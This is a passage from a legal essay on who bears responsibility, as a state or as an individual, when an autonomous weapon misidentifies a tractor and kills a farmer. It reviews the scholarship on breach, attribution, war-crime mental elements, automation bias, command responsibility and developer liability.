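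Much therefore depends on how much care the law demands. Some experts propose the "reasonable commander" standard, under which the decision-maker must have done what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances with the information reasonably available. A commander fails this test if the testers had warned her about the tractor and she launched without finding out who farmed the valley, but she passes if the cause was a sensor that cracked in flight and nobody could have foreseen it.

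The hardest case is when the testers knew about the tractor but never passed the information on. The commander acted reasonably on what she knew, but the testers work for the same state, and Bo and colleagues stress that state responsibility is collective. An investigator could therefore ask whether the state as a whole took feasible precautions, given what its people knew. This seems the better approach, because otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by keeping its commanders ignorant.

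Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers list possible failures during development and classify them as accidents or errors. The list would help investigators, but it would miss failures nobody had imagined, and developers have an interest in classifying failures as accidents. Stankevičiūtė and Romanovska (2025) propose strict technical performance criteria and clear liability mechanisms. The criteria would make some breaches easier to prove, although no single error rate suits every setting.

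### Connecting the breach to the state

Attribution is the easier condition to meet when the people involved are soldiers. Armed forces are organs of the state, so the commander's launch is an act of her state even if she exceeded her orders.

Bo and colleagues are more cautious because many people share in the decisions behind a strike with an AWS. Some states and experts think that IHL makes one person, usually the commander, responsible for all the legal judgements. Others think that the whole chain of command can share them. On either view, it may be difficult to say where the breach occurred. Participants in the 2022 workshop spoke of a state's "meta-responsibility" to organise its chain of command so that somebody performs each duty.

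Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility. Her main example is an army base guarded by an automated gun. Villagers carrying machetes flee an attack at night and run towards the base, and the system flags them as a threat. In one version, sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire. If no other precaution was feasible, this is an honest and reasonable mistake, so there is no breach and the state is not responsible. It makes no difference whether the false information came from software or from a sentry. In the other version, the gun fires by itself, and Pacholska finds that the army plainly did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful and is attributable to the state.

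This is convincing about attribution but less reassuring about breach. The second answer is easy because sentries were nearby and could have looked. But nobody is watching the road in the valley, and states disagree about how much a user must verify before launching. The farmer's death could therefore count as an honest mistake for which no state is responsible. Pacholska is right that this gap comes from IHL and existed before AI. But if armed forces carry out more strikes without anyone looking at the target, there may be more deaths for which no state is responsible. Bo and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that AWS exacerbate old difficulties, so the two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

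Boutin also finds no responsibility gap for states but reasons differently. The Commission's articles deal only with human conduct, so one must identify the human conduct that contributed to the breach. If a weapon operates by itself after activation, the relevant conduct is mainly that of the people who chose to deploy it and set its limits. An operator's power to abort the attack matters little if there is hardly time to use it. If software recommends targets, the relevance of the operator's conduct depends on whether the operator could really assess the recommendation or merely approved it.

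Boutin argues that the human conduct must have a causal link to the breach, but Pacholska says nobody has to prove one. The disagreement hardly affects the farmer's case, since the launch plainly contributed to his death. It could matter if the only careless person was an official who approved the purchase years earlier.

Pacholska suggests treating a future weapon that could change its own rules of operation as an agent of the state, in the same way as a state organ. Otherwise, a commander might have to face disciplinary or criminal charges for the state to be responsible, even if she had used a tested weapon in the conditions for which it was tested. Boutin is wary of a similar idea because it might suggest that machines have moral agency or legal personality, an implication that Pacholska expressly rejects. A more practical weakness of Pacholska's proposal is that it deals only with attribution.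 If violating the rule of distinction requires intent, somebody would still have to decide what the weapon intended.

Strict liability would avoid that problem, because a state would have to pay for certain harm however careful it had been. States can already be liable in this way for damage from space objects. Boutin thinks that states should discuss strict liability for military AI but notes that it would need new rules. It would at least cover the harm caused by the cracked sensor, for which the farmer's family may get nothing under present law.

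Among later writers, Piri (2025) agrees that AI creates no conceptual obstacle to state responsibility and that responsibility can arise before anyone uses the weapon. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, describes accountability as unclear and spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers. Both can be right, because even when the law clearly makes the state responsible, an investigator would still have to find out which of those people made the mistake.

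### Private developers

If a private company wrote the recognition software, its acts are not normally those of the state, but Bo and colleagues describe three ways in which the state could still be responsible. If the company worked under the state's instructions, direction or control, its conduct is attributable to the state. If the state acquired a privately developed weapon and reviewed it badly or not at all, it is responsible for that failure. The state may also have failed in its duty to take reasonable measures, such as regulation, to prevent private developers from causing violations, though it is uncertain what this duty requires.

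Boutin goes further and derives a duty of "compliance by design" from existing law. Under this duty, states must take their legal obligations into account throughout the design, training and testing of military AI, and must halt or redesign a system that cannot comply. A state that buys a system from others must ask for the relevant information and test the system itself, and commercial secrecy or technical complexity does not excuse a failure to do so. On this reading, a ministry that accepted the manufacturer's 5% figure without asking which vehicles had caused the errors would probably be responsible for that omission. The reading is demanding, given how general the underlying duties are, and governments have not clearly accepted it. But it places the obligation on people who could have easily discovered the problem with the tractor before anyone was at risk.

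### States that supply weapons or support others

If another state supplied the munition, three sets of rules might apply to the supplier. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. A broad reading, which some dispute, also requires them to try to prevent violations by other states. Article 16 of the Commission's articles makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act, though lawyers disagree about whether the aiding state must also intend to help the violation. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to transfer weapons that they know will be used for war crimes, and otherwise requires them to assess the risk of serious violations. Boutin argues that the treaty also covers military AI for use in weapons systems.

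A supplier that knew nothing of the fault would probably not be responsible for one farmer's death. Its position would change if it kept delivering the munitions after repeated reports of farmers' deaths. According to Boutin, Article 16 requires actual knowledge, while under Common Article 1 it can be enough that a state should have known.

Zigane applies Article 16 to American aid to Israel and finds that its conditions appear to be met, because UN reports had described Israeli violations, some involving AI. Zigane treats the violations as established and infers from the American policy of supporting Israel's operations that the United States meant to facilitate unlawful acts. The American government would surely contest both points. Much of the debate about Israel also concerns decision-support software rather than AWS.

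Attribution is harder when a state backs an armed group. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have had effective control over the operation in which the violation occurred. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of the group, such as a role in planning and coordinating its military actions. Zigane prefers the tribunal's test for AI-enabled weapons because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. However, the Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

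States other than the injured one may also take lawful measures to end serious violations, such as suspending arms exports. Zigane finds them reluctant because of alliances and the economic interests of the arms trade. Governments often compensate victims without admitting liability, and Pacholska notes that they do so for obvious violations as well as honest mistakes. The farmer's family could therefore receive money without learning whether the strike was lawful.

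## Establishing the criminal responsibility of individuals

To convict someone of a war crime over the farmer's death, a prosecutor must prove four things, which Bo and colleagues set out for unlawful attacks. First, a human being must have acted in connection with an armed conflict. Second, that person's conduct must fit the definition of a war crime (the material element). Third, the person must have had the required state of mind (the mental element). Fourth, the person must have taken part in a way that the law punishes, such as by committing the crime, ordering it or helping someone else commit it (the mode of responsibility).

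The main definitions come from AP I and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). National laws sometimes differ from both, so the same launch could be a crime in one court but not in another.

### Who acts when the weapon strikes

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even if the weapon fails and hits something the user never meant to hit. Gaeta therefore rejects the argument, which a defence lawyer might make, that the munition rather than the commander attacked the farmer because nobody chose the tractor as a target. Traditional criminal law requires an act to be willed by a person, although a few theorists hold that any movement of a machine can count as a criminal act, whether or not anybody willed it.

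Gaeta's best evidence is the Elements of Crimes, the document that spells out the offences in the Rome Statute. It lists the requirement that the accused "directed an attack" separately from the requirement that civilians were its object. The commander directed an attack when she launched the weapon. The farmer's civilian status is a circumstance of that attack, and whether she knew of it concerns her state of mind. Gaeta compares the commander to the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot that ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. An American court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car.

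This is convincing for the person who launches the weapon but less clear for an operator who only watches. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) assumes for the sake of argument that someone supervising a weapon's choices is "directing an attack".

### Which attacks are war crimes

Under AP I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute has no such requirement for attacks on civilians, so an ICC prosecutor could bring a case even if the farmer had escaped unhurt. Bo and colleagues expect the AP I requirement to be harder to prove with an AWS, because nobody may be able to explain how the system reached its decision. That difficulty seems small here, because the prosecutor has to show that the munition killed the farmer, which does not require explaining why the software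 matched his tractor.

A bigger problem is that neither treaty defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack. AP I uses the phrase, but only for an attack launched knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. The Rome Statute's version is narrower still, because the losses must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. One farmer's death would hardly meet that test if the munitions stopped a column of tanks. According to Gaeta, the ICC can apparently punish only this kind of indiscriminate attack without proof of intent to attack civilians, and only in wars between states. The Statute also criminalizes the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only those that are comprehensively prohibited and listed in an annex.

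The prosecutor can instead argue that an attack with no specific target was an attack on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was receptive to this argument. As Coco notes, ICC judges have also treated an attack's indiscriminate character as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. A commander who never checks whether civilians are in the target area may breach IHL, but a criminal court could use that failure only as evidence that she meant to hit civilians.

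Failures to stop an attack raise a different difficulty. An operator watching a video feed from the munition might recognise the tractor in time to abort, but do nothing. The launch was lawful because nobody expected a tractor, and the operator commits no new act after forming a guilty mind. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* summarises Bo's later article on the problem.

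AP I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to do so. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law has a general rule that a person can commit a war crime by omission, and the drafters of the Rome Statute dropped a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on its requirements. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks that a user who has a duty to stop the weapon and deliberately does not may be guilty of committing the crime. An ICC prosecutor might also argue that the operator was still "directing" the attack, which Gaeta interprets as covering every step of the decision-making. Either approach would apply to the operator in this example. But if only operators who can abort an attack risk prosecution for not doing so, armed forces have a reason to buy munitions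 that nobody can recall.

### What the commander had in mind

AP I requires the accused to have acted "wilfully", while the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". The table applies both standards to versions of the invented case, each ending in a farmer's death.

| State of mind | What the commander did | AP I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Set the profile to match tractors, to drive the farmers out | Guilty | Guilty |
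| Near-certainty | Launched knowing that the tanks had left and only tractors that fit the profile remained | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| Recklessness | Launched into the busy valley knowing the risk, although she could have waited | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Negligence | Never read the warning about the tractor in the manual | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unforeseeable accident | Launched with due care, after which a sensor cracked in flight | Not guilty | Not guilty |

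Under the Rome Statute, intent includes knowing that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so near-certainty of harming civilians probably counts as intent. At least one leading scholar, Kai Ambos, would require that the attacker aimed to harm civilians. A single launch of three munitions in the busy valley has about a 44% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle, which is well short of near-certainty. If the commander repeats the launch in the same traffic every day for a week, the chance rises to about 98%. A prosecutor would therefore want to charge the week as a whole, and the defence would insist on considering each launch separately.

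The treaties differ most over recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and deliberately taking it without justification. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I says that "wilfully" includes recklessness, and the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed, although some scholars still dispute this. Under the Rome Statute, ICC judges held in 2009 that the accused must have been close to certain of the result. This standard excludes *dolus eventualis*, which in continental European law means foreseeing a harmful result as possible and accepting it.

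The question is not fully settled, because the Statute's provision on attacking civilians uses the word "intentionally", which might have a meaning of its own. Gaeta quotes Bo's view that the court faces an "either/or situation". If "intentionally" includes the most serious forms of risk-taking, the court can punish most indiscriminate attacks; otherwise, it can punish only a minority of them.

The AP I standard is also too broad if taken literally. According to the commentary, a reckless person "accepts the possibility" of a result without being certain of it. That describes every commander who has read that the munition has a 5% error rate, including one who launches it in the quiet valley for good reasons. The standard is workable only if the risk must also be unjustified, which depends on the unsettled question of how much risk IHL allows.

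Coco gives the example of a general who recklessly sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. He could be guilty of a war crime if the applicable law punishes recklessness, but under the ICC's strict standard, the prosecutor would have to show that he was practically certain of the result. Some scholars would treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would make it easier to convict a general who refuses to read the incident reports. Coco doubts that this would be enough, because the general might still not have intended to attack civilians.

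What a user should have known also depends on what other people told her. Bo and colleagues think users may assume that the engineers and testers before them acted in good faith. If the weapon's manual forbids its use near farms and the commander uses it there anyway, that is evidence of knowledge or intent. But she has a good defence if the testers left the tractor out of the manual.

### Negligence and automation bias

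Negligence, the failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed, is not enough for a war crime under either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others treat such carelessness as a disciplinary or administrative matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing might apply to some cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when other information contradicts it, makes negligence harder to prove. In experiments that Coco describes, people helped by a computer did better than people without one when the computer worked and worse when it made a mistake, even though they could overrule it. Pilots trusted systems for detecting engine fires even after experimenters had told them the systems could fail. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The operators,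 who had about a minute to decide, trusted the machine and shot the aircraft down, killing its two crew members.

Operators are more likely to overtrust a machine when it has worked well for a long time or when they have other tasks to do. So they may be least likely to catch a munition's mistakes when it rarely makes them.

Bo and colleagues regard automation bias as an obstacle to holding people responsible for negligence, because it can prevent users from becoming aware of a risk. Coco argues that the bias will usually rule out intent, knowledge and recklessness but perhaps not negligence. He is right that negligence may still apply, because it does not require awareness of the risk. But the prosecutor must still show that a reasonable operator with the same screen, the same training and the same thirty seconds would have noticed the tractor. If most trained operators would have missed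 it, automation bias remains an obstacle to holding the operator responsible for negligence.

Under the ICC's rules, an honest mistake about the target excuses the accused even if it was unreasonable, although judges may take a very unreasonable mistake as a sign that it was not honest. An operator who never questions the machine is therefore safer from prosecution than one who has doubts and approves the strike anyway. Lowering the standard from intent to recklessness would not change this. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports Bo's conclusion that people working with such machines would often not meet even the lower standards.

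Coco suggests better training, interfaces that make errors easier to spot, and requiring operators to explain why they approved or did not veto a strike. These explanations would at least give a court some evidence of what the operators were thinking. But training people to distrust machines can also be dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, reportedly in part because they did not trust their computer's assessment.

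### Superiors

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if subordinates commit war crimes and the superior fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. This standard is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent, so some writers see the doctrine as a way to close the accountability gap.

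Command responsibility works badly if the munition is treated as the subordinate, because the doctrine requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, and a munition cannot have a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concluded that command responsibility would therefore never be available for fully autonomous weapons. Bo and colleagues add that treating a weapon as a subordinate conflicts with the GGE's own guiding principles, which warn against anthropomorphising such systems.

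Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias try to avoid the problem by defining a crime as any prohibited act, whether or not the one who performs it is culpable. They would expect commanders to keep up with the technology and would consider it negligent to ignore an available software update that makes a weapon more accurate. Coco sees the appeal of their definition but finds no support for it in practice or case law.

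Treating the human operator as the subordinate is more natural, but it does not help much. If the operator honestly mistook the tractor for a tank, there is no crime for her general to prevent. The "should have known" standard lowers what the prosecutor must prove about the general, but not about the operator. Command responsibility is useful mainly when a subordinate had a guilty mind, for instance if operators knowingly let munitions hit tractors and the general ignored the reports. Gaeta's account makes the doctrine unnecessary for a commander who launches the weapon herself, because the attack is her own act.

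*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting command responsibility and the rules on accomplices to crimes that AI systems generate. An adaptation that removed the need for a guilty subordinate would change the law considerably, and states would probably have to agree to it in a treaty or statute.

### Developers

The engineers and testers may have known more about the tractor than anyone else. The obvious charge against them is aiding and abetting, because it can cover help given long before the crime and far from it. Bo and colleagues find several obstacles to this charge.

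A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and engineers usually work in peacetime. Gaeta thinks that in principle this rules out charges against programmers. Bo and colleagues are less categorical, since engineers may update the software during the war. However, Gaeta raises the possibility that Article 36 could be read as binding the individuals who develop or acquire a weapon as well as the state, so that a serious failure to check the weapon's legality could be a crime. She says this idea still needs study.

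The developer's help must also have had a substantial effect on the crime, which is hard to prove when several teams wrote and tested the software. The Rome Statute further requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A tester who knew about the tractor and kept quiet to meet a deadline did not have that purpose. Other international tribunals have required only that the accused knew they were assisting a crime, so the tester would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard.

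But even then, the tester can be an accomplice only if the commander committed a crime, and she committed none if she reasonably believed that the munitions would hit only tanks. Coco makes the same objection to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which members of a criminal plan are also liable for its foreseeable consequences.

Developers who intend the harm are easier to convict. Coco gives the example of a cyber specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons will strike hospitals. If a court accepts that corrupting the data was an "attack", the specialist committed the crime directly. The Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent. A tester who hid the fault because he wanted farmers to die might be guilty on this basis, since he used an unwitting commander to kill them, but a careless tester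 would still escape conviction.

### When nobody is guilty

In many versions of the case, then, the farmer is killed without anyone committing a war crime. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Kevin Jon Heller argues that people also make targeting mistakes, and that AWS would make fewer because they lack human biases and emotions. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo's reply, disputes that gaps in accountability for such mistakes are inevitable.

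Heller has a point about honest mistakes, since a pilot who reasonably takes a tractor for a tank is not a war criminal either. The comparison is weaker for reckless users. Whether they escape punishment depends on the mental element the crime requires, which states could change. Jens Ohlin has proposed a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests considering negligence or even strict liability for crimes involving these weapons, perhaps with lower sentences. A negligence offence would cover a commander who never read the manual, but it could also send a junior operator to prison for a mistake that the weapon's designers made likely. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes a separate regime of civil liability to complement criminal law.

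*War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Lewis 2023) argues that the debate involves three notions. Responsibility covers the state's breach and the individual's crime, and liability covers several further ways in which a state might have to answer for harm. Accountability, for Lewis, means explaining what happened and facing political, legal or social consequences if the explanation is missing or inadequate. Bo and colleagues use the word mainly for legal consequences. In Lewis's broader sense, a failed prosecution need not leave an accountability gap. A parliament could make the defence minister explain why the testers' note never reached the commander, and could force a resignation if the answer was poor.

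This is a useful correction, because some writers assume that if no one is convicted, there is no remedy. But it depends on people being able to make a government explain itself, and a foreign farmer's family has no vote in that government's elections. Gaeta and Lewis are not entirely outside critics, since both took part in SIPRI's 2022 workshop and commented on the report.

### What the 2022 report recommends

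The first of Bo and colleagues' three recommendations to states is to work out what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires, and of whom. This would give a court a standard for judging whether a commander took an unjustified risk.

When many people shape a strike, it is hard to find out what each of them knew, so the reports also ask states to share how they review weapons, train and advise their forces, and investigate harm. This exchange could produce decision logs and written descriptions of each person's role.

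The remaining recommendation is to set concrete limits and requirements. States would identify technical features that make a weapon indiscriminate or its effects untraceable, and define the intent, knowledge and care they expect from each role. They would also define "responsible reliance", meaning when a user may safely trust decisions others made earlier. This would help commanders whom testers failed to warn, as well as prosecutors handling cases against commanders who avoided learning about a problem.

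These are sensible steps, but they would not by themselves make recklessness a crime under the Rome Statute, which the GGE cannot amend. Nor would they provide the guilty subordinate that command responsibility requires. A national parliament could act sooner, and Bo and colleagues note that states could already accept *dolus eventualis* in their own laws.

Boulanin and Bo restated the argument in March 2023 in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, published on the ICRC's blog. They again ask states to clarify the law, and they want the GGE to spell out what a "responsible human chain of command" looks like. They are firmer about traceability, which they would make a condition for lawful use. They think any ban on unacceptable AWS should expressly cover designs that prevent investigators from finding the cause of harm, which could include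 unexplainable machine-learning algorithms. They also say that the machine-learning techniques then used for target recognition were not explainable, so such a ban could have covered every AWS that relied on them.
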